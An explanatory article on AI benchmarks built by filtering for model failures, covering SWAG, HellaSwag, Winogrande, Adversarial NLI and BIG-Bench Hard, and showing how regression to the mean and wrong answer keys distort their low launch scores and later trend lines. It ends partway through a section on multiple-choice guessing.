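# Test sets built from AI models' failures, and how to read their low first scores

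## Why some AI tests start near zero

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that people use to measure and compare AI models. An answer key gives the response that the test's makers count as correct for each question, and a model's accuracy is the percentage of its responses that match the key. Developers publish these scores when they release a model. Buyers use them to choose a product, and policymakers use them to judge how capable the technology is and how fast it is changing.

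Most benchmarks eventually become saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a test saturated when its scores no longer separate the best models and are close to the highest level observed. The paper compared the gap between the first and fifth models with the statistical uncertainty in the scores on 60 widely used language benchmarks, and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. For example, accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, reached 93% in 2025, against 81.2% for human experts, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. GPQA had lasted longer than most benchmarks. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research group Epoch AI, said on a podcast that he counts its two years of useful life as a success, and the host said most benchmarks last a matter of months.

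### Discarding the easy questions

A saturated test consists largely of questions that nearly every model answers correctly. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 models on 23,250 questions from 18 tests that combine images with text. The models' average accuracy was above 90% on 49.7% of the questions. Such questions cost money to run and hardly help distinguish a good model from a better one, so the obvious remedy is to remove them.

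MMLU-Pro was built in 2024 from MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark* describes how its developers put each MMLU question to eight models and removed the 5,886 that most of the eight got right. They also raised the number of answer options from four to ten. The new test separated models better. GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo were one percentage point apart on MMLU but nine points apart on MMLU-Pro. By early 2026, though, the leading 15 models all scored above 87% on MMLU-Pro, according to Stanford HAI.

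Some test makers keep only the questions that existing models got wrong. They start with a candidate pool, which is all the questions they collected before discarding any for being too easy. A filter model, which papers often call the adversary, is a model the makers used to decide which questions to keep. The filtered set is what remains after they remove the questions that the filter models answered correctly. An outside model is one that played no part in the filtering. A model's launch score is its score on the filtered set when the test came out.

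Test builders have a professional incentive to make launch scores low, since a test with very low first scores looks hard and leaves room for later models to improve. Burnham recalls that it used to be "too easy to make a benchmark that started at zero"; it takes more ingenuity now that models are stronger. Shashwat Goel, a critic of the practice, says test builders are often advised to push launch scores as low as they can, and he quotes one of the creators of the coding benchmark SWE-bench as an example.

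Forecasters also want tests that start low, because these leave room to track progress for longer. They plot the best score at each date, draw a line through the points and read off when it will reach a given level. More elaborate methods pool many tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts model capabilities and benchmark difficulties on a common scale, so that a difference in capability can be converted into a length of time, such as a sixth of a year of progress. If the scores are distorted, the forecast dates will be wrong too.

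### From 0% to 70% with no gain in ability

*What does your benchmark actually measure?* (Goel, 2026) illustrates the distortion with an example. Suppose the candidate pool holds 100 questions and a leading model answers 70 of them correctly. The makers discard those 70 and publish the other 30. That model's launch score is 0% because the makers kept only the questions it got wrong.

Now suppose a second model would also answer 70% of the pool correctly, and its errors are unrelated to the first model's. The first model's failure on a question then doesn't help predict whether the second will fail it. The second model has a 70% chance of answering each of the 30 published questions correctly, just as it had on the 70 discarded ones, so its expected score is 21 out of 30, or 70%. A chart of the test would show a jump of 70 points between two models of equal ability.

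Goel rejects the assumption and calls it a "grave sin". Models tend to fail on the same questions, and many of the 70 discarded questions may have been easier for any model built like current ones. At the opposite extreme, a second model that failed on exactly the same 30 questions would also score 0%, and the filter would not have distorted the comparison.

The figures in *MMGist* give a rough idea of how far real models are from failing independently. All 12 models failed on 695 of the 23,250 questions. If each model had failed on half of the questions, independently of the others, we would expect all 12 to fail on about six. Shared failure is therefore common, and the full 70-point leap is not a realistic forecast for a real test. Goel's weaker claim still holds. If the filter picked up any randomness at all, scores will afterwards grow faster than the ability behind them.

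### Regression to the mean

Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean. Cases picked for an extreme result on a noisy measure tend to be less extreme when measured again. Suppose a school gives all its pupils a spelling test and sends the twenty with the lowest marks to a special class. Some of the twenty spell badly. Others spell tolerably well but had a headache that morning or met the few words they didn't know. If the school tests the twenty again a week later, their average will rise even if the class taught them nothing, because most of the headaches will have gone. The same thing happens with the questions in a filtered benchmark. The makers selected them for one bad result, so the average result improves on the next measurement.

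In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) gave 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions to two successive versions of a small Meta model, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, ten times each. Overall accuracy rose only from 37.0% to 38.6%. He then set aside the questions that both versions always got wrong or always got right, and grouped the rest by the older version's results. On the 454 questions that the older version got right at most twice in ten tries, the newer version did reliably better on 163 and reliably worse on none. On the 187 that the older version got right at least eight times, the newer one did reliably worse on 105 and better on none. A test built only from the questions the older version usually failed would therefore have shown a large improvement, while one built only from those it usually got right would have shown a large decline.

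Part of this lopsidedness is unavoidable, since a question at the bottom of the scale has almost no room to fall. Cacioli also found that the newer version did worse in physics and better in law, economics and psychology, which regression to the mean cannot explain. A model of this size is also far from the frontier. Still, the overall gain was only 1.6 points, which suggests that a small change can make results on the bottom questions look much better.

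### What a low launch score can contain

A wrong answer doesn't show why a model failed, and a low first score can have four different causes. The test is meant to measure only one of them, real difficulty, which means that answering a question takes an ability current models lack. Goel advises test makers to work out what separates the questions they kept from the ones they discarded, because later models will raise their scores by improving at that, and it may not be the skill the test is named for.

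Other failures happen by chance, because most models produce their answers with some randomness. A filter that allows one attempt per question therefore keeps some questions that the filter model can usually answer. For example, it has a 40% chance of keeping a question that the model answers correctly 60% of the time. When the model takes the test again, many of these failures do not recur, so its score rises with no gain in ability. This rise is the rebound. Chance also affects comparisons between models. Between the two Llama versions, one attempt per question suggested a change on 329 questions, but ten attempts showed no reliable change on 83 of them, about a quarter.

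The filter model also has weaknesses of its own. It fails some questions every time that an equally able model from another developer, or its own successor, would answer. Most of the 163 improvements in Cacioli's study probably belong here, because his repeated attempts agreed closely, so the older version's failures were mostly stable.

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports a similar result for legal multiple-choice questions, where filtering against one model left a shortcut open to others. The shortcut was guessing the right option without seeing the question, and the filter removed items until one model could do no better than chance this way. On the remaining items, eleven other models from eight developers, shown only the options, still reached on average 46% of the accuracy they had when they could also see the question. Accuracy on the options alone rose with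 general ability, so some of this reflects stronger models, not just different ones.

The last component is the wrong key, an official answer that is mistaken, so a correct response counts as an error. Filtering for questions that models fail raises the share with wrong keys, because a good model that answers one correctly appears to fail it, and the makers keep the question as a hard one. When Yuan and colleagues checked by hand the 695 questions that all 12 models had failed, they found that 27.8% were defective because of a mistaken key, an ambiguous question or a scoring rule that could not recognise a right answer. Some of the shared failures therefore came from these defects rather than from difficulty.

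Defects lower scores on ordinary benchmarks as well. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), removing tasks flagged by an automated audit raised the average model score on all five benchmarks examined, by roughly 13 percentage points on one of them. Wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions also limit the score that even a perfect model could get. This limit, called the noise ceiling, may be well below 100% on a filtered set.

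The four components behave differently when someone runs the test again, which is what makes it possible to tell them apart.

| Why the filter model failed | The same model tries again | An equally able outside model | A much abler model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real difficulty | Usually fails | Usually fails | Often succeeds |
| Chance failure | Often succeeds | Often succeeds | Usually succeeds |
| Weakness peculiar to the filter model | Fails | Often succeeds | Usually succeeds |
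| Wrong key | Usually "fails" | Usually "fails" | "Fails" whenever it is right |

### The level and the slope

A low first score can mislead readers about how well models do a task and how fast they are improving at it. Readers make the first mistake when they treat the score as a measure of what models cannot do. In Goel's example, a model does 70% of a task, and then a new test built from its failures spreads online as proof that language models can't do the task.

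The same caution applies to more careful work. For *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had linguists write sentences in 30 languages for models to judge as grammatical or not, and then select the hardest. Most models did little better than guessing. The best scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the linguists. This is good evidence that linguists can find sentences that strong models misjudge, but much weaker evidence of how often the same models would misjudge an ordinary sentence. Burkert and colleagues state that they did not sample the sentences to represent ordinary text or learners' errors.

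When a filter has pushed a test's starting scores down, the rise in scores over the first months after the test comes out can overstate the speed of AI progress. Some of the rise is the rebound, and some comes from new models that lack the filter models' particular weaknesses. Stanford HAI cites a gain of 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test on which scores began below 10%, as a sign that AI capability is outpacing its benchmarks. Models did improve greatly that year, on other tests too, so the filter would explain only part of the gain.

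A reader who makes both errors will underrate the models at launch and then overrate how fast they improved, and the first impression will seem to confirm the second. If the test's makers report that the filter model answered 70% of the candidate questions correctly, readers have no reason to think it incapable, but a line through later scores on the filtered set still starts from an artificial zero. Goel also expects people to lose trust in the scores. If they see large jumps on one test after another but notice no matching change in their own use of the models, they learn to ignore the jumps.

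Anyone judging a test built from AI models' failures should first find out how its questions were filtered, then calculate how much scores would rebound by chance alone, measure whether the models used as filters are penalized more than others, and check the surviving questions for wrong answer keys. Correcting the slope of the scores is worthwhile only after these checks, and the record of Humanity's Last Exam makes it possible to try. The same checks also help people build hard tests whose first scores can be trusted.

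## How to establish what filter a test went through

Test makers usually describe the filter in the data collection section of their paper. They may call it "adversarial filtering", "model in the loop" or "semi-adversarial", all of which mean that some model's answers helped decide what went into the test. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, distinguish between discarding the easy items in an existing collection and having people write new items while a live model tries to answer them. Other test makers have filtered only the wrong answer options, or whole tasks, or whole topics. The procedure matters because some procedures force the filter model's launch score to zero and others barely affect it.

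The best-known tests of this kind date from 2018 to 2022, but their scores are still used in current trend lines. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities includes developers' reported scores on Adversarial NLI, BIG-Bench Hard, HellaSwag and Winogrande.

### Swapping wrong options until a classifier fails

SWAG is a test of common sense. Each question gives the start of a video caption, such as a woman sitting down at a piano, and asks which of four endings comes next. The right answer is the ending from the real caption. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) had a language model write 1,023 wrong endings for each caption. Language models of that time had a recognisable style, so the filter was meant to remove endings that could let a program pick out the human sentence without any grasp of the scene.

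The makers gave each caption nine provisional wrong endings. They trained a classifier on a random 80% of the questions to tell real endings from machine-written ones, then ran it on the other 20%. They counted a wrong ending as too easy if the classifier scored it below the real one. In each question, they replaced two of these easy endings with others from the stock of 1,023 that the classifier scored higher. They repeated this with a new random split each time, and over many rounds the classifier's accuracy fell from about 60% to close to chance. Crowd workers then checked the remaining endings, and the makers dropped any that the workers called gibberish or preferred to the real one. When the test was released, the best model scored 59.2%, compared with 88% for five crowd workers voting together.

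The classifiers in this filter were deliberately weak and judged style by sentence length, word choice and the pattern of common words. The model that scored 59.2% was outside the filter, so its score did not come from selecting questions it had failed. The filter had a different weakness, which showed later that year when Google released BERT, a stronger language model that soon scored over 86%.

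Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated in *HellaSwag* why BERT did so well on SWAG. BERT scored 86.7% on the full questions and 74.8% when they trained and tested it on the endings alone, without the captions. Most of its success therefore came from telling human sentences from machine ones. When they ran the swapping procedure again with BERT as the classifier, however many of the old endings they swapped, its accuracy never fell below about 75%. SWAG's filter had removed the stylistic clues that 2018's simple classifiers could use but left others that BERT could use. Much of the jump from 59% to 86% came from those remaining clues rather than from better common sense.

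HellaSwag, the replacement for SWAG, used BERT-Large as the filter model, had OpenAI's first GPT model write the wrong endings, and added passages from how-to articles. At launch, BERT-Large scored 47.3%, the best of the models tested even though the questions had been filtered against it. People scored 95.6%. The model that had led on SWAG dropped to 33.3%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

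Human checking raised these scores considerably. On the video captions, BERT scored 25.5% straight after the filtering, but people scored only 60%, because many of the swapped-in endings were reasonable. The makers then replaced endings that crowd workers rated as realistic and kept the captions on which workers agreed most. After that, people reached 94%, and BERT scored 51.7% on the published test questions from this source. Much of BERT's low first score had come from wrong options that were not clearly wrong. Readers therefore need to know whether a filter's results date from before or after the human check.

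HellaSwag is still widely used, though it is close to solved. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen 2.5, an open model with 32 billion parameters, got about 92% when it could see all four endings. A newer model also annotated more than 10,000 questions for the paper, and found utterly implausible wrong endings in 85.1% of them and more than one correct ending in 8%. Deleting the passage to be continued left about 68% of the tested models' predictions unchanged. Later models can more easily recognize the machine-written endings that BERT struggled to tell from human writing in 2019, so HellaSwag scores partly measure the ability to spot an early GPT's prose.

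### AFLite: removing what simple classifiers can predict

*WinoGrande* (2019) is modeled on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 problems written by a few experts. The problems come in pairs that differ by a word or so. In one pair, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large or too small, and the reader has to say what "it" refers to. By 2019, models were getting about 90% of these problems right. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues suspected that the models were exploiting word associations. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators," for example, a program can work out who "they" are just from the association between lions and predators.

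Crowd workers wrote 77,000 new questions, and other workers checked them and passed 53,000. The makers then applied AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, which works like this:

1. Train RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on 6,000 of the questions, and throw those questions away.
2. Use this RoBERTa to turn each of the other 47,000 questions into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content.
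3. Train 64 simple linear classifiers to predict the right answer from the embedding alone, each on a different random 10,000 questions.
4. Have every classifier predict the questions it did not train on, and work out for each question what share of these predictions were correct.
5. Remove the 500 questions with the highest shares, but only those with a share of at least 75%.
6. Repeat from step 3 until fewer than 500 questions qualify, or fewer than 10,000 remain.

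The process left 12,282 questions, of which 1,767 became the test set.

AFLite uses linear classifiers, which cannot reason about whether a trophy fits in a suitcase. If such a classifier reliably predicts the answer to a question after training on other questions, some pattern must run through the whole collection. In one such pattern, pleasant words tended to go with the right answer when the sentence was pleasant. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) formally defines the bias of a set as the best accuracy that classifiers of a given type can reach on questions held out from their training. The goal is to find the least biased subset of at least some minimum size. Checking every subset is impossible in practice, so AFLite approximates the answer by repeatedly removing the most predictable questions. On SNLI, an older test of whether one sentence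 follows from another, this filtering lowered the best model's accuracy from 92% to 62%, while people still did well.

The 75% threshold is applied to fewer predictions per question as the set shrinks. In the first round, each classifier leaves out 37,000 of the 47,000 questions, so a question gets about 50 predictions. By the last round, the classifiers train on most of the remaining questions, and a question gets about a dozen. A paper's summary rarely includes these details, but a reader can work them out from the settings.

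AFLite removes only the questions that most of the simple classifiers get right, so the test can still include questions that a fully trained RoBERTa answers correctly. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on Winogrande at launch, against 94% for people and 50% for guessing. It reached that score after training on some 41,000 questions, including those the filter had removed. When Sakaguchi and colleagues trained it only on the 9,248 surviving questions reserved for training, it did no better than chance, as they mention in a footnote. A trend line for Winogrande could therefore have started at 50% or 79% with the same filter and model, depending on the training data.

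The filter also changed what kind of test Winogrande was, because it often removed one sentence of a pair and left the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues put the share of unpaired questions at about a third, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts it at slightly more than half and objects that many of the surviving sentences are not real Winograd schemas. Winogrande also has little room left for higher scores. The leading system had reached 91.2% by 2022, though according to the same paper there had been little progress in common sense. Among more general models, *WinoWhat* (2025) lists GPT-4 at 87.5%, with a few worked examples in the prompt, and Google's Gemma 2 27B at 83.7%.

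### Writing questions against a live model

For *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), paid writers composed new statements to fool a model, rather than filtering an existing pool. NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a short text makes a statement definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Each writer received a passage and one of these three labels, and was asked for a statement that fit the label but that the model would misjudge. After each attempt, the writer immediately saw the probability that the model gave to each label. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones.

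Two other people then checked each statement that had fooled the model, and a third settled disagreements. The makers paid the writers a bonus for statements that passed this check and built the test sets entirely from them. After each round, they trained a stronger model, partly on the new data, and had the writers try to fool it.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter model | BERT-Large | Several RoBERTa models, also trained on round 1 | Several RoBERTa models, also trained on rounds 1 and 2 |
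| Tries per passage | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Submissions the model got wrong | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Wrong, and confirmed by checkers | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Filter model's launch score | 0% | 19.3% | 20.4% |
| Best model's launch score | 73.8% | 50.7% | 48.3% |

Guessing would give 33%. BERT scored 0% in round 1 because the test consisted of its errors and it always gives the same answer to the same question. In the later rounds, the makers picked a RoBERTa model at random for each turn to stop writers from exploiting the quirks of a single model. As a group, these models could then score above zero, though they stayed well below chance. The best model on round 1 was a RoBERTa trained on data from all three rounds. On rounds 2 and 3, the best was XLNet, which has a different architecture but had the same training.

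A comparison in the same paper shows how little a zero can mean. A RoBERTa model trained on the same two older datasets as BERT scored 47.6% on round 1, but it beat BERT by only one point on one of those datasets and about four on the other.

The checkers confirmed 62% of the apparent failures in round 1 and only about half in the later rounds. Without the checkers, a large share of the "hard" questions would have had labels that other people disputed. As models improve and real failures get rarer, bad labels can make up more of the apparent failures.

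Adversarial NLI has lasted better than the other tests from that period. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) measured average scores over its three rounds of 71.4% for GPT-4o, 75.2% for Qwen3.8-27B and 77.9% for Grok 4.7, the last on a smaller sample. The RoBERTa that Nie and colleagues released scored 56.1%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also deleted all the nouns from the questions. Models that answered without reasoning first kept 36–72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, an unfiltered test of the same kind, but only 14–29% on Adversarial NLI. Writing questions to fool a model seems to have produced questions with fewer shortcuts, as the makers of Adversarial NLI hoped. Humanity's Last Exam later put experts' questions to several leading models before accepting them.

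### Editing until failure

Any account of a filter should state how many tries an author had. Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 80% of the time. An author who submits one such question has a 20% chance of getting it past the model. An author who may submit five variants needs the model to fail on only one. The chance that the model answers all five correctly is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the author has a 67% chance of success. With ten tries, the chance rises to 89%. Even if the model is right 95% of the time, an author with ten tries has a 40% chance of success.

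The published set holds only failures, however many tries were allowed, so the model's score on the logged answers is 0%. If the makers also announce that two thirds of their authors' questions stumped the model, readers will think the model is much weaker than it is. Readers can estimate the failure rate per try from that share. When a share *s* of questions got through within *k* tries, the rate was about 1 − (1 − *s*)^(1/*k*), which gives 20% for a share of 67% in five tries.

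Giving writers more tries can hide a model's progress, as the figures for Adversarial NLI show. In round 1, BERT failed on 29.7% of submissions, so a writer with five tries would have fooled it 83% of the time. The models in round 2 failed on only 16.6% of submissions, but writers had ten tries, which gives 84%. For round 3 the figure is 85%. By this estimate, the writers' success rate hardly changed between rounds 1 and 2, while the models' error rate nearly halved. The estimate assumes that every try was equally likely to succeed, but writers learned from the probabilities on their screens, and some passages gave them less to work with than others.

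The effect of editing questions until the model fails depends on the type of model. A classifier like BERT gives the same answer each time it sees the same question, so a writer who keeps editing ends up with a stable failure, quite possibly one specific to that model. A chatbot's answers vary, so a writer who changes a comma and tries again may only be resubmitting until the model fails by chance. Some edits do make a question harder. A log of the rejected drafts would help to distinguish these cases, so it is worth asking the test's makers for one.

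### Choosing whole tasks

The makers of BIG-Bench Hard (2022) selected whole tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of 204 tasks from 450 authors. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists their selection rules. They dropped tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no human scores, or answers that a program could not easily mark. They also dropped every task on which the best reported model beat the average human rater. Twenty-three tasks remained. The makers then drew up to 250 questions at random from each, 6,511 in all, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

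Only the comparison with human raters counts as a filter here, and it is a mild one. The makers kept or dropped whole tasks, so the set includes many questions that the models had answered correctly. Chance also affects a model's average on a task much less than it affects a single answer. With 103 questions, the standard error of that average is at most about five percentage points, and with 250 it is about three. A task may have been kept only because the best model's score was slightly low by chance, but then that model's next score would be only a few points higher. The threshold was also relative to the human average, so a task on which a model scored 70% would stay if people averaged 75%.

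This kind of selection does not remove shortcuts within a task. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) note in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* that in one BIG-Bench Hard task on geometric shapes, any drawing with three line commands is a triangle. By early 2025 the best models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, and developers had stopped including it in their latest reports.

Kazemi and colleagues replaced all 23 tasks with harder ones, using a procedure much closer to editing until failure. They used two Gemini models as references, one general-purpose and one specialised in reasoning, and revised each task until both scored below 70%. Usually they looked only at the scores, but sometimes they studied how a model had solved a task. When they made the true-or-false expressions longer, for instance, accuracy stayed high because the model was treating each one as a line of Python code, so they rewrote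 the task so that this no longer worked. The change may well make the task a better test of reasoning, but it also targets these two models' methods.

The launch scores were 9.8% for the best general-purpose model and 44.8% for the best reasoning model. These are harmonic means over the 23 tasks, which a few very low scores can pull down sharply. The paper also gives the highest accuracies for the two kinds of model as 23.9% and 54.2%, presumably ordinary averages. The choice of average may therefore have lowered the 9.8% score more than the filter did.

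### Automated search for weak topics

*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2025) starts from a broad field, such as history, and has GPT-4 propose topics within it. GPT-4 writes a small set of questions on each topic using the relevant Wikipedia articles, and a second model answers them without the articles. The program adds each topic and the second model's accuracy to a running list. GPT-4 reads this list before proposing the next batch, with instructions to look for topics where accuracy will be low. *AutoBencher* discards topics that are too obscure, judged for example by how many people view the Wikipedia pages.

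At the end, the program picks the topics with the highest total for difficulty, separability and novelty. Difficulty is one minus the best model's accuracy, and separability is how far apart the models' scores are. Novelty is one minus the correlation between the ranking of models on the new questions and the ranking that older tests would predict. The best model's accuracy on the resulting tests was 22% lower than on human-made tests such as MMLU.

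The filter here selects topics rather than individual questions. No question has to be a failure, so the launch scores are not zero by construction. Regression to the mean therefore applies to topics, and a fresh set of questions on a chosen topic would probably be a little easier. The novelty measure adds to this effect because it favours topics where a usually strong model does badly. Li and colleagues found that Gemini Pro did worse than some much smaller models on Fordism and the Permian extinction. This is useful to Gemini's developers, but it is a poor starting point for a trend line because a developer can fill a gap like that without improving the model in general.

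### Three rules for a single question

For tests filtered question by question, the main thing to find out is what happened to questions that only some filter models got right. Suppose three filter models each answer 80% of a 1,000-question pool correctly, with unrelated errors. If the makers keep only the questions that all three were logged as getting wrong, they keep about 8, and every filter model has a launch score of 0%.

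If they remove only the questions every model solves, 512 questions go and 488 stay. Each model answered 288 of these correctly, so its launch score is 59%. A reader who knows the size of the pool can undo this filter by adding the 512 back, which gives each model 800 correct answers, or 80% of the pool. The filter doesn't change the gap between any two models, counted in questions. Scores on logged failures can't be corrected this way, because every filter model scores zero. Real models share many of their errors, which would raise the 8 and lower the 488, but the two filters would still differ in this way. The rules for MMLU-Pro and Winogrande, which remove questions that most models or classifiers get right, fall between these two.

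Some hard tests were written without checking the problems against a model. The experts behind the original Winograd Schema Challenge tried to write problems that word statistics could not solve, and kept what they wrote. Among the results that Sakaguchi and colleagues collected, a system from 2016 scored 52.8%, where guessing gives 50%. One from 2018 scored 63.8%, and their own RoBERTa reached 90.1% in 2019. Later researchers found that word associations gave away 13.5% of the problems, but nobody had selected the problems because a particular model happened to fail them, so a filter can't explain the low start or the steep rise. A low first score therefore doesn't prove that a test was filtered. A test described as expert-written may still have been filtered, because an expert today can easily try a draft on a chatbot and drop it if the chatbot gets it right.

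### A checklist to fill in from the paper

A model that cannot answer a multiple-choice question will still guess right some of the time. A filter that keeps only the four-option questions a model fails will discard about a quarter of those the model cannot answer, and the model will score about 25% on the kept questions if it guesses again. Some makers allow for this by requiring several failures or setting a separate threshold, so it helps to check whether a test has such a rule.

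The other thing to establish is where the launch scores came from. If the makers reported the same answers they used for filtering, a filter model's 0% is not a new measurement. If that model's answers vary between runs, running it again gives a fairer first score. A classifier like BERT gives the same answers each time, so only a model that wasn't used in the filter is informative.

Where a paper leaves an entry blank, ask the makers. Until they answer, work with both the mildest and the harshest reading.

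| Entry | What to write down | Adversarial NLI, round 1 | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter models | Names, versions and training | BERT-Large, trained on two older inference datasets | 64 linear classifiers on RoBERTa embeddings |
| Attempts per question | How many answers decided whether it stayed | One per submission | About 50 predictions in the first round, about 12 in the last |
| Threshold | The result that kept or removed a question | Keep if the model is wrong and checkers confirm the label | Remove if at least 75% of predictions are right, up to 500 a round |
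| Multiple choice | Number of options and any allowance for guessing | Three labels, no allowance | Two options, with a threshold well above the 50% from guessing |
| Edits | Whether authors could revise after seeing the model's answer, and how often | Yes, up to five tries | No |
| Pool and set | Questions before and after the filter | About 19,000 submissions, 1,000 test questions | 47,000 before, 12,282 after, 1,767 of them for testing |
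| Launch scores | Whether they come from new runs | Filter model at 0% by design | Yes, a newly trained RoBERTa at 79.1% |

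## How to calculate the rebound that chance alone produces

Suppose a candidate pool contains 300 questions. On any one attempt, the filter model has a 90% chance of answering each of the first 100 correctly, a 50% chance on each of the next 100, and a 10% chance on each of the last 100, so its expected score on the pool is 50%. The makers give it one attempt at each question and keep the ones it fails. On average they keep 10 questions from the easiest group, 50 from the middle and 90 from the hardest, and the model's launch score on these 150 is 0%. If the same model takes the filtered set again, on average it will get 9, 25 and 9 right, which is 43 out of 150, or 29%.

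More than half of that rebound comes from the middle group, where the model's answers vary most from run to run. Calculating the rebound for a real test requires knowing how the filter model's chances of success are spread over the pool of questions and how many attempts it had at each one.

### One filter model

Let *p* be the probability that the filter model answers a given question correctly on one attempt. Statisticians often describe how *p* varies across questions with a Beta distribution, whose shape depends on two positive numbers, *a* and *b*. The average of *p*, and so the model's expected score on the pool, is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Beta(1,1) is flat, so every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally common. Beta(0.3,0.3) also averages 50% but is U-shaped, so the model gets most questions nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

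The makers keep a question only if the model fails it in all *k* attempts. The expected score on a new run follows in four steps:

1. In the pool, the density of *p* is proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) × (1−*p*)^(*b*−1).
2. A question survives the filter with probability (1−*p*)^*k*. Multiplying the two gives *p*^(*a*−1) × (1−*p*)^(*b*+*k*−1).
3. This is the density of another Beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*+*k*).
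4. Its average is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *k*), which is the same model's expected score when it takes the filtered set again.

The numbers *a* and *b* work like counts of right and wrong answers, and the filter adds *k* to *b*. The table gives the expected score on a new run and, in brackets, the share of the pool that passes the filter.

| Spread of *p* | Pool score | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
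|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1), flat | 50% | 33% (50%) | 14% (17%) | 8% (9%) |
| Beta(0.3,0.3), U-shaped | 50% | 19% (50%) | 5% (31%) | 3% (25%) |
| Beta(1.4,0.6) | 70% | 47% (30%) | 20% (6%) | 12% (2%) |
| Beta(0.42,0.18), U-shaped | 70% | 26% (30%) | 8% (15%) | 4% (11%) |

The rebound is large when a model's answers vary from run to run, and giving the filter model more attempts shrinks it. Both effects are easier to see when the formula is written as the pool score times (*a*+*b*)/(*a*+*b*+*k*). When *a* + *b* is very large, every question has about the same *p*, and the model's score returns to the full pool score, as in Goel's example, where it jumps from 0% to 70%. When *a* + *b* is close to zero, the model gives the same answer every time and there is no rebound.

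Fewer questions survive when the model gets extra attempts. On the flat pool, makers who want 500 questions need about 1,000 candidates with one attempt and 3,000 with five.

The value of *k* should count only failures on the final wording, so it is 1 for a question that an author edited until the model failed. The rebound happens only once, because every score after the launch score has the same expected value.

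### Finding the spread

Test makers who logged two runs over the whole pool can calculate the rebound from a one-attempt filter without assuming any distribution. They take the questions the model failed on the first run and count how many it got right on the second.

For more attempts, pass@k gives the same information. It is the share of questions a model answers correctly at least once in *k* attempts. The rebound after *k* attempts is the rise from pass@k to pass@(k+1), divided by the share of questions still unsolved after *k*. For example, if a model solves 50% of a pool in one attempt and 60% within two, the rebound from a one-attempt filter is 10/50, or 20%. The Beta formula agrees with this rule. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) gives the chance that all *k* attempts fail when *p* follows a Beta distribution. Dividing the chance for *k* + 1 attempts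 by the chance for *k* gives (*b*+*k*)/(*a*+*b*+*k*), which is one minus the rebound.

If the makers logged several attempts per question but fewer than they need, they can fit *a* and *b* to the counts. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, choose the values that make the observed numbers of right answers most likely. When checked against 10,000 real attempts per problem, their predictions were more accurate than those from a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the success rates. Their predictions also improved when they made more of their attempts on the hardest problems, because success over many attempts depends mostly on the questions with *p* near zero. These questions also matter most after a strict filter, because it removes most of the others.

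The Beta distribution has worked fairly well for language models. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) fitted it to several models' failure rates on coding and mathematics tasks, where most questions were difficult and the models solved a minority of them after enough tries. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) fits it to ten answers per question on 1,400 questions. These methods treat attempts at the same question as independent, so they don't apply if the model can see its earlier failures and learn from them.

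A Beta distribution also leaves out questions that the model can never get right, such as those with a wrong key. Suppose these make up 10% of a pool and the rest follow a flat distribution. After five failed attempts, the impossible questions make up 40% of the filtered set, and the expected score on a new run is 9% instead of 14%. A small rebound may therefore mean that the questions are hard or that many of them are broken.

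Often there is only one run over the pool. The share of questions kept is then one minus the pool score, which doesn't show the spread. A reader can at best calculate the rebound for a flat pool and for a U-shaped one and treat the results as a rough range.

Results from one mathematics contest suggest that the range of possible rebounds from chance alone can be wide. Epoch AI's *Math competitions* looked at the harder half of the problems from HMMT, a contest organised by students at Harvard and MIT. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78% on these 15 problems and solved all but one of them at least once. It ran four times on each problem and gave 13 wrong answers out of 60, nine of them on problems it solved in another run. A filter that kept one run's failures would have kept about three problems. GPT-5's expected score on them in another run would have been between 23% and 69%, depending on whether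 those nine failures fell on a few problems or many. Fifteen problems are too few for a better estimate, but even the low end is well above zero.

### Guessing on multiple-choice questions

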